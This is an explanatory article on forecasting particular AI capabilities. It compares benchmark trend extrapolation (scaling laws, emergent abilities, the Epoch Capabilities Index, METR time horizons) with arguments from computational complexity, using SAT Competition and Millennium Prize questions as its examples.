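# Forecasting specific capabilities of advanced AI: trend extrapolation and the limits set by computational complexity

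## What is being forecast, and which two kinds of argument are used?

Forecasting specific capabilities of AI means estimating whether, and by when, an AI system will be able to do a particular task to a stated standard. The task might be to prove a named conjecture, schedule an airline's crews or write a program that finds faults in chip designs. Forecasters rely mostly on two kinds of argument. One extends the trend in measured performance. The other is based on theorems from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, showing that a problem is hard for every algorithm.

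For example, a forecaster might ask whether, by the end of 2030, an AI system will write a program that solves every problem in the main track of the SAT Competition. SAT is short for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of yes/no variables makes a logical formula true. The competition is a yearly contest between solvers, which are programs that work on this problem.

"AI will be much better by 2030" does not answer the question. Someone could be certain of it and still not know what to expect here, because the last few problems might be ones that no program can finish in the time allowed. A system with ordinary abilities elsewhere might still succeed if those problems shared some feature that a good programmer could exploit. The statement also doesn't define "much better", so nobody could use the AI systems of 2030 to show that it was wrong.

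### What makes a forecast specific

Even the question about the competition is too vague to bet on until whoever asks it specifies the task, the standard, the date, the resources allowed and the resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for deciding whether the event has happened.

It is hard to define the task being forecast. Satisfiability has infinitely many instances, where an instance is one concrete case of a computational problem, here one formula. The SAT Competition's main track uses between 300 and 600 of them, according to its *Competition Tracks*, and they change from year to year. For 2026, each main-track team had to submit 20 new instances. At least ten of these had to be too hard for the solver MiniSat to finish within a minute but easy enough for the team's own solver to finish within an hour. The contest therefore tends to get harder as solvers improve, and solving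 "every problem in 2030" may be no closer in 2030 than it is now. Restricting the question to the 2026 instances creates a different difficulty, because they have already been used in a contest and a program could simply store the answers.

The choice of standard can reverse a ranking. The organisers rank solvers by PAR-2, the average running time over all instances, with each unsolved instance counted as twice the time limit. Lower scores are better. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, a solver that finishes nine out of ten instances in 4,900 seconds each scores 5,410, and one that finishes eight out of ten in 100 seconds each scores 2,080. The second solver ranks higher under PAR-2, even though it solved fewer instances.

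Computing resources matter just as much. At the 2026 contest, the best sequential solver finished 276 instances with 5,000 seconds for each, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) by SAtRes, a research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that enters the contest. The best solver on 32 processor cores finished 300 with 1,000 seconds for each, and the only qualified entrant on 800 cores finished 301 with 200 seconds for each. These limits equal 5,000, 32,000 and 160,000 core-seconds per instance. The comparison is rough because the machines differ, but a forecast that "a solver will finish 300 instances" had already come true on 32 cores and not on one.

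A forecaster also has to decide beforehand what counts as the work of an AI system. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language models plan and write changes to a solver over many cycles of testing, and reports that the resulting solvers outperformed the winners of the 2025 SAT Competition. SATLUTION started from five existing 2024 solvers, however, and it is unclear whether "an AI system wrote it" covers such a case. The contest's rules could also settle a carelessly worded question for reasons unrelated to capability. The competition places AI-generated solvers in separate sub-tracks and bars them from the regular prizes, so "will an AI-generated solver win the main prize?" resolves to no under those rules, however good the solver is.

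Questions about mathematics raise the same difficulty. Someone at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson how much longer it would be before an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A claimed proof appeared the next day (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). "Proves" might mean that a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, accepts the argument, that referees accept it, or that mathematicians understand it.

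Forecasters on the site Metaculus have answered several questions about the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the oldest of which, the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859 (Clay Mathematics Institute, *The Millennium Prize Problems*). *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. A looser question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), has neither condition in its title. In November 2025 forecasters gave the looser event a 38% chance. Their median date was September 2031 for the next solution by anyone and June 2035 for the strict event, though only 20 people had answered the strict version. The gap of almost four years partly reflects doubt about AI, but the requirements for independence and peer review must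 also account for some of it.

Ambiguities in a forecasting question sometimes emerge only after it is published. Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?*, on a play-money prediction market, counts a proof only if the AI came up with a key part of it. A user asked whether a later AI proof would count if people had found the first one, and the question's writer agreed that the wording was ambiguous and promised to modify it. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* lets humans design, train and prompt the model, and requires a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that the Clay Mathematics Institute has accepted. Such rules matter because credit can be disputed, as it was after OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a dispute covered in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*.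 Some questions can't be fixed by better wording. *Long list of AI questions* marks those that nobody could resolve with a reasonable amount of effort, and suggests having a "resolution council" judge them subjectively instead.

With these points settled, the opening question can be stated in more detail. By 31 December 2030, will a solver whose code an AI system wrote from scratch decide all 400 formulas in an unpublished set drawn from the same sources as those of the 2026 contest? The solver may use up to 5,000 seconds and 32 GB of memory per formula on a single core, and an independent checker must accept its answers.

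### The trend argument

A trend argument starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The forecaster records the best score at each date, fits a curve to those scores, and extrapolates by extending the curve beyond the data. If scores have risen along a straight line, s(t) = a + bt, the line reaches a required score c at the date t = (c − a)/b. A curve that flattens near the top is better suited to a score that cannot exceed 100%, and an exponential curve to a quantity that grows by the same factor every year. The lead time is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. For example, a forecast made at the end of 2026 about the end of 2030 has a lead time of roughly four years.

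For the satisfiability question, a forecaster could run each year's winning solver on the same formulas and the same machine, plot the number solved against the year, and extend the curve to estimate when it will reach 400.

CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, calls this first-order forecasting. The chapter contrasts it with zeroth-order forecasting, which uses the average of three to five comparable past cases as the baseline and projects no trend. Its example of a steady trend is the computing power that goes into frontier AI models, which has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, computing power would grow about 311-fold (4.2⁴) over a lead time of four years.

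The forecast assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue, though CeSIA notes that physical or economic constraints must eventually end such trends. Forecasting a specific capability also requires a link between computing power and performance, since 311 times the computing power does not translate by itself into a number of formulas solved. Even a trend in the right score is not enough to answer a question about "all 400", because the answer depends on the hardest few tasks, and a rise in the overall score from 90% to 95% doesn't show which tasks remain.

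### The hardness argument

The other argument begins with the problem and leaves the record of past systems aside. A small formula shows what is at stake:

(A or not B) and (B or C) and (not A or not C)

Setting A and B to yes and C to no makes each bracket true, and anyone can confirm this by reading the formula once. Finding that setting is harder, because three variables allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments, of which two work here. Adding the brackets (A or B) and (not A or C) excludes both, leaving the formula with no solution.

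An algorithm here means a step-by-step procedure that ends with the correct answer on every instance. The simplest one tries every assignment, which takes up to 2ⁿ steps for n variables. This growth is exponential because each additional variable multiplies the number of steps by a constant factor, in this case two. Under polynomial growth, the number of steps stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

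| Variables (n) | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | about 10⁶ |
| 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | about 10¹² |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 10³⁰ |

A computer that tests a billion assignments per second can test every assignment of 40 variables in about 18 minutes. With 100 variables, it would need some 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more variables in the same time.

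Complexity theorists sort yes/no problems by this kind of growth. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time on every instance. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, such as a satisfying assignment. The definition does not require such a proof for a "no". In the main track of the SAT Competition, solvers have to support a "no" with a proof file. The competition allows 5,000 seconds for the solver and 45,000 for the software that checks the proof.

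A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-hard by giving a method that quickly converts any instance of any NP problem into a formula with the same answer. Richard Karp extended the technique a year later. He explains in *P Versus NP* that researchers have since used it to show that, for thousands of problems from science, engineering and commerce, either all have polynomial-time algorithms or none do. These problems are NP-complete, meaning that they are both NP-hard and in NP.

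The P versus NP question is whether any of them has a polynomial-time algorithm. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, compare it to Sudoku, where checking a completed grid takes seconds but completing it may take an evening. When they wrote, on 28 November 2026, nobody had publicly settled the question, and most computer scientists believed that P does not equal NP. If that is right, satisfiability has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it doesn't follow that the running time must be 2ⁿ, or even exponential. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that it claims solves 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, in less than exponential though more than polynomial time. Root.cz reported in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* that the proof assistant Lean had verified a slightly weaker version and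 that specialists were organising an independent review.

When applied to a forecast, the hardness argument starts from the premise that the capability in question requires solving an NP-hard problem. If P does not equal NP, no algorithm solves that problem in polynomial time on every instance. The computation required therefore outgrows any realistic supply of computers as instances get larger. An AI system runs on computers like any other program, so the conclusion is that it will not have the capability in 2030 or at any later date.

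Some writers apply similar reasoning to AI as a whole. Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that computational hardness is a more reliable basis than intuitions about intelligence for judging what AI can do. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reconstructs, and then rejects, a version that the technologist Ramez Naam put forward. In Gwern's reconstruction, most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard and can be solved only at small sizes, so even the best agent will handle instances only slightly larger than its rivals can.

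All of this concerns algorithms with a guarantee for every instance. A heuristic is a method that often finds good answers but has no such guarantee. One simple heuristic for satisfiability starts from a random assignment and repeatedly switches whichever variable repairs the most brackets. It may find a solution within moments, or it may get stuck, which does not prove that the formula has no solution.

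### Why the arguments can disagree

Suppose the curve for the 400 formulas reaches the top in 2029. Someone who extrapolates the trend will then answer yes for 2030. Someone who starts from the NP-hardness of satisfiability will expect a few formulas to stay unsolved and answer no.

Both can have reasoned correctly from their evidence, because the evidence concerns different things. The curve describes 400 formulas of the sizes people happened to submit, and programs that may fail on other formulas, whereas the theorem covers formulas of every size and requires success on even the hardest. *10 quick takes about AGI* applies this distinction to a superintelligence. If P does not equal NP, even a superintelligence could have no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for arbitrary instances of an NP-hard problem, but it might still solve a particular instance by exploiting some regularity in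 it, using a heuristic, or finding a way around the problem. The classification can still be useful to a forecaster. A reader who replied to Gwern on the forum LessWrong called complexity a decent guide to practical difficulty, especially where the result covers typical instances and approximate answers.

The two arguments can also disagree in the opposite direction. Scores on a benchmark may stay flat for years, which suggests that AI won't gain the capability, while no theorem rules out someone finding a fast method next month. Both arguments are of little use for forecasting whether AI will settle a single named conjecture, because complexity limits apply to whole classes of problems and no past score includes that conjecture.

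How much weight either argument deserves depends on three questions that a forecaster has to settle separately. The first is whether anyone can predict a single achievement, as opposed to a total over many tasks. The second is how far ahead a trend can be extrapolated before the forecast loses its value. The third is what hardness results imply for the systems that people actually build, if those systems use methods without guarantees.

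## How well do benchmark trends predict the next score?

The most careful trend forecasts of AI performance come from developers of language models, who cannot afford to repeat their largest training runs. They train a series of small models, fit a curve relating performance to computing power, and extend it to the model they plan to build. They control the data and the training method throughout. Someone who extends scores by date also has to guess the computing power, data and training method, and will usually do worse.

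Forecasters often predict a benchmark score in two steps. They first use computing power to predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and then use the loss to predict the score.

### From computing power to loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be 0.69 if p were always 50% and 0.22 if p were always 80%. Developers measure the computation used in training by counting FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations.

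Loss falls with training compute C along a power law:

L(C) = E + λC^(−η)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute the developers add, because text is never fully predictable. They estimate E, λ and η from the small models. If η were 0.05, for example, a thousand times the compute would cut the part of the loss above E by 29%.

Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, and this one has a good record. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted it to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, the company used the fit to predict the model's final loss, and the prediction was accurate. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models on three collections of web text and used small ones to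 predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on 900 billion tokens. The small runs took 300 times less compute, and the prediction was off by 0.7%.

To reach this accuracy, Gadre and colleagues searched through 435 models to find four small designs that lay on a common curve, and runs with only five tokens per parameter still did not fit it. The law also holds only for particular kinds of text. For models trained on filtered English web pages, forecasts of loss were reliable on German text but often badly wrong on computer code.

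### From loss to a score

A fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 does not tell anyone whether a model can write a working program, so the forecaster needs a second curve. Gadre and colleagues used

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

where Err is the share of questions that a model gets wrong, averaged over a set of tasks. A model with very high loss has an error rate near ε, and k and γ determine how fast errors fall as the loss falls. Putting the predicted loss into this formula gives a predicted error rate.

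Over a wider range, scores usually follow an S-shaped curve that is flat near the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cite a 2024 study by Owen for this shape, and for the observation that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part. Two invented curves show why:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Score on curve A | Score on curve B |
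|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| 10²¹ | 0.25% | 0.67% |
| 10²² | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | 12% |

On a benchmark of 200 questions, both curves imply no more than about four correct answers for every model up to 10²² FLOPs. Those results can't show which curve is right, even though the curves differ by 38 percentage points at 10²⁴ FLOPs. Forecasting is also hard on the steep part of a curve, because a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the predicted score.

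When OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it avoided the flat part of the curve by leaving out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Before training finished, it registered predictions based on models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

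The forecast was a success, but it is only weak evidence that new capabilities can be predicted. OpenAI left out the problems that smaller models almost never solved, which are the ones a forecaster would most want predictions for. For the remaining problems, OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Even a perfect forecast of this average would not show which problems the model can solve, because two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average logarithm as two problems at 30% each. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

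Gadre and colleagues compared predictions for single tasks with predictions for the average over 17 tasks. They predicted the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from runs that used 20 times less compute. The table gives each miss as a percentage of the true error rate, so an 80% miss on a true error rate of 30% would be 24 percentage points.

| Training text | ARC-Easy (science questions) | LAMBADA (missing last word) | OpenBookQA (science questions) | HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | Average of 17 tasks |
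|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

Averages are easier to predict because misses in opposite directions cancel out. If predictions for single tasks typically missed by 10 points, and the misses were unrelated, the prediction for the average of 17 tasks would typically miss by only 2.4 points. The good result in the last column also depended on the choice of tasks and models. From 46 tasks, Gadre and colleagues picked 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters already scored ten points above chance. Leaving the largest model out of the fit raised the RedPajama error from 0.05% to 10.6%.

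### How often single tasks follow the curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined how scores on all 46 tasks changed as loss fell. Scores on only 18 tasks (39%) improved along a smooth curve that a simple transformation turns into a straight line. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated too much to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

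A task's trend could also change between experiments. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, where three showed a different trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but climbed steadily in the other, which offered more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of loss.

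The 39% success rate comes from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, some of which scored close to chance on the harder tasks, so it is not a reliable estimate for such forecasts in general. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better measurement methods may overcome the problem. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is much more optimistic. It concludes that accuracy scales predictably with training compute and that a simple law can connect the two directly, without using loss as an intermediate step. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), this direct approach fits the law only to models that already score above chance.

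Van Adrichem and colleagues, a group at Stanford University, tackle the flat part of the curve itself. They make a benchmark easier by giving the model hints, such as the first 30% of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden. Small models that score almost nothing without help then begin to succeed, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints grow. The researchers fit one S-shaped surface to model size and hint level together:

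score = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of training compute or model size, and H is the amount of help. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) produces the S shape. A and L are the curve's upper and lower limits, and F is a floor for models that can't do the task yet. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

Across several families of models and three benchmarks of mathematics and expert knowledge, the median error fell from 21 percentage points with a standard curve to 4.3 with hints. The standard curve failed most clearly on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. When fitted to two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, it predicted a score close to 100% for a much larger one. The true score was 12%, and the forecast with hints missed it by 3 points.

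The test was easier than many real forecasts, however. Van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, since predicting another zero would have been trivial, so their results don't show how well the method predicts a capability that no model yet has. Only one of their five model families used the same recipe for every model. On that family, a version of the method that uses help from a stronger model missed by 3.3 points on average, but by 10.2 when the researchers used only the original training runs, mostly one for each amount of compute. All three kinds of hint that they tested drew on a worked solution to every problem, so they can't be used for a conjecture that nobody has proved.

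Both links also cover only pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training on instructions and human preferences can change scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same. A forecaster who knew a model's pretraining compute exactly could therefore still mispredict its score.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

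Sudden rises in scores are the most serious problem for extrapolation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the sudden rises came from how researchers scored the models.

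Their explanation is easiest to see in a task that needs ten correct steps in a row and gives no credit for nine. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task requires every step to be correct, steady improvement on the individual steps produces a steep rise in the success rate on the whole task. Small test sets make the rise look even more abrupt. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time would score zero on a benchmark of 100 ten-step tasks about nine times out of ten, and a researcher might conclude that the model lacked the ability completely.

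This explanation shows that a score can jump without any jump inside the model, and that a flat line of zeros may hide steady progress. A forecaster can therefore measure accuracy on the individual steps and calculate success on the whole task, but small differences in step accuracy produce large differences in the result. A step accuracy between 85% and 95% gives a task success rate between 20% and 60%. Real tasks also rarely have a known number of equally difficult steps, and a model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than p¹⁰. A smoother metric doesn't help someone who needs the whole task done, because for them the change from 11% to 90% is real.

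Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict, even though the tests don't require a chain of steps. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 4% and the most probable wrong option 3%, with the rest spread over words that are not among the options. It picks the right answer. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%, so it picks the wrong one, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model did. Predicting accuracy therefore also requires predicting how the probability of each wrong option will change.

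The researchers measured how closely the score on each question rose with training compute, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they scored the log-probability of the right answer among all possible tokens. When they compared the right answer only with the listed options, the share fell to 40%, and it fell further when they scored plain accuracy. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, did not restore the correlation, so smoother scoring does not always make scores easier to predict.

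Some jumps also appear under a different scoring method. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, lists cases in which training runs that differ only in their random starting point end up in two separate groups. Each run either acquires the ability or doesn't, so a forecaster could at best give the probability that the next run will succeed, even though the average over many runs can rise gradually.

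The choice of score can change which of two models ranks higher. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on a set of difficult expert questions, first by average accuracy and then by whether at least one of k attempts succeeded. The two rankings agreed fairly well for k = 5 and hardly at all for k = 50. Anyone forecasting near-zero scores therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance, just as the time limit had to be fixed in the question about SAT solvers.

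### One index from many benchmarks

Averages are easier to predict than single tasks, so it makes sense to pool as many benchmarks as possible. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it says draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. Pooling also makes it possible to keep measuring progress after a single benchmark saturates and stops being useful.

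A plain average would not work, because different models have taken different tests. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all possible combinations. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of the model, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. At that rate, a year's progress would raise a score of 50% to about 75% on a benchmark with α_b = 2.

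The published index uses a different scale, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which did not separate models by type, found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon, a measure based on the length of tasks, also sped up in 2024.

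The resulting line is very straight, running from about 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extended to 1 January 2027, it reaches 170, and Epoch AI gives a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. That interval spans almost nine months of progress at the current rate. It depends on the line staying straight, but the pace changed in 2024 and could change again. Forecasters also need to specify which edition of the index their forecast will be judged against, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive, and old values can move by a few points.

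The index trend is smooth, but an index value does not measure performance on any single task. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, and their prediction errors illustrate this. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Several Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Two models with the same index value can therefore perform differently on the task being forecast.

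Using an index forecast to predict a benchmark score requires the benchmark's difficulty and steepness, which Ho and colleagues can estimate only from the scores of models already tested on it. For the newest and hardest benchmarks, most of these scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, which would make forecasts based on it predict success too late.

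Even a correct forecast of a benchmark score might not be enough to predict whether a solver will solve all 400 satisfiability formulas. If it had a 99% chance of solving each formula, independently of the others, its expected score would be 396, but its chance of solving all 400 would be about 2%. At 99.9% per formula, the expected score would rise only to 399.6, but the chance of solving them all would rise to about 67%.

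### Predicting success task by task

Another approach predicts the score on each task from the task's properties instead of predicting an average score. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) takes a step in this direction by using a model's scores on standard benchmarks in place of its training compute, which lets forecasters combine models from different developers. The paper's predictions were registered in advance and later checked against newly released models.

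*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) predicts performance on individual questions. Language models first use written rubrics to rate the demands of each question. The researchers then build a profile of each AI system's abilities from the questions it gets right and wrong. Finally, a separate program called an assessor uses a question's demands to estimate the chance that a system will answer it correctly.

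In principle, this is what a forecast of a specific capability needs, because it predicts performance on a particular task. Suppose a system almost always succeeds on tasks that need little specialist knowledge and only short chains of reasoning, and almost always fails on tasks that need a lot of specialist knowledge and long chains of reasoning. An assessor could then estimate where a new task falls between these extremes, which isn't possible from a benchmark average.

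Two problems remain when the task lies in the future. First, an ability profile describes an existing system, so a forecaster has to extrapolate each ability to predict its successor's profile, and each extrapolation has all the difficulties of trend forecasting. Second, the ratings must capture whatever makes the task hard. For a scheduling problem, that might be a hidden regularity that neither a person nor a language model would notice in the description. For an unproved conjecture, the raters would have to judge the demands of a proof that nobody has seen.

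## Why do extrapolations become unreliable further ahead?

A ten-year extrapolation has more ways to fail than a one-year extrapolation. Chance events add up, and a small error in the estimated growth rate compounds. The trend may stop following the curve that fitted past data, or whatever drove it may run out. By the forecast date, the benchmark may no longer be able to measure the best systems.

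### Chance and the growth rate

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much error comes from chance and how much from an uncertain growth rate. Their subject was the cost of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. Let y be the logarithm of the cost. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

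The shocks have standard deviation K, and their effects last because an unusually good year raises the starting point for every later year. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, then adds that average to the latest value once for each year of lead time.

Over a lead time of t years, the new shocks contribute a variance of tK² to the error. The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its own variance is K²/m, and using it t times multiplies that by t². Together:

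variance of the error = K²(t + t²/m)

With ten past changes (m = 10), the formula gives these values:

| Lead time t | From new shocks (t) | From the drift (t²/m) | Total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.05 K |
| 4 years | 4 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 2.4 K |
| 10 years | 10 | 10 | 20 | 4.5 K |

Uncertainty about the drift adds little to the forecast error at first. It adds as much as chance does when the lead time equals the length of the record, and more after that. A longer record reduces only the error from estimating the drift. If the forecaster must also estimate K from the same m changes, the expected squared error grows by a further factor of (m−1)/(m−3), which is 9/7 here.

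The cost of transistors, for example, fell by about 39% a year, with K = 0.24. At that rate, the cost would fall 148-fold in ten years, but the typical error is a factor of 2.9 in either direction, so the actual fall could easily be 51-fold or 434-fold. At one year, the typical error is a factor of 1.3. The errors look milder when expressed as dates. A forecast of when the cost will reach a given level would typically miss by about six months at a lead time of one year and by about two years at a lead time of ten.

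Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. They made more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with lead time much as the theory predicts, once it allows for shocks in neighbouring years to be similar. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

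The test was somewhat generous because it excluded 13 other technologies for lack of clear improvement, judged from the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with K rising by about three quarters of any increase in the yearly rate of improvement. If AI follows the same pattern, its fast progress makes it harder to forecast.

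### METR's time horizon

The best-known extrapolation in AI comes from METR, a research non-profit, and uses a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may itself take more or less than two hours.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. The longest take people up to 30 hours. Professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length T of each. Every model then made about eight attempts at each task, and the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

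P(success) = σ(β(log h − log T))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the previous section, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when T equals h. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. With a fivefold gap, a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes completes 80% of tasks that take a person 64 minutes and 20% of those that take about 27 hours.

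A second fit relates the logarithm of the horizon h to the model's release date. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Over the whole period, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. o3 was above the fitted line, so growth may have sped up.

METR revised its tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and put Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, at 320 minutes. The doubling time now depended on where the record began: 196 days for the series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A projection with doubling time d (in days) and lead time t (in years) is

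h(t) = 320 minutes × 2^(365t/d)

| Time after Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days | Fastest ÷ slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 19 hours | 37 hours | 92 hours | 5 |
| 2 years | 70 hours | 254 hours | 1,570 hours | 22 |
| 3 years | 256 hours | 1,750 hours | 27,000 hours | 105 |

After three years, the slowest of the three projections reaches tasks that take a person about six working weeks, and the fastest reaches tasks that take more than 13 working years. All three start from the same model and use the same measurements. The record since 2019 has more data, but much of it describes older ways of building models. The record since 2024 is more relevant but much shorter. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their own version of the recent trend because it was based on seven models.

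Errors in the starting time horizon affect a forecast far less than errors in the doubling time. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a 39-minute horizon that doubles every 218 days reaches tasks that take a working month (167 hours) in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8. In March 2026 METR made a correction that cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A cut of that size delays the dates in the projections above by only one to two months.

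Kwa and colleagues estimated that a one-month horizon would arrive around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 instead gives February 2027, September 2027 or July 2028, depending on which of the three doubling times is used. These dates are one to two and a half years earlier, and two fall outside the original interval. That interval covered noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models, but not changes in the trend or whether the tasks resemble real work, which the researchers said accounted for most of their uncertainty.

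Later projections share this weakness. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to tasks that would take a person a working year, and calculates uncertainty bands by resampling the models 10,000 times. The paper acknowledges that these bands cover variation across the selected models but not uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

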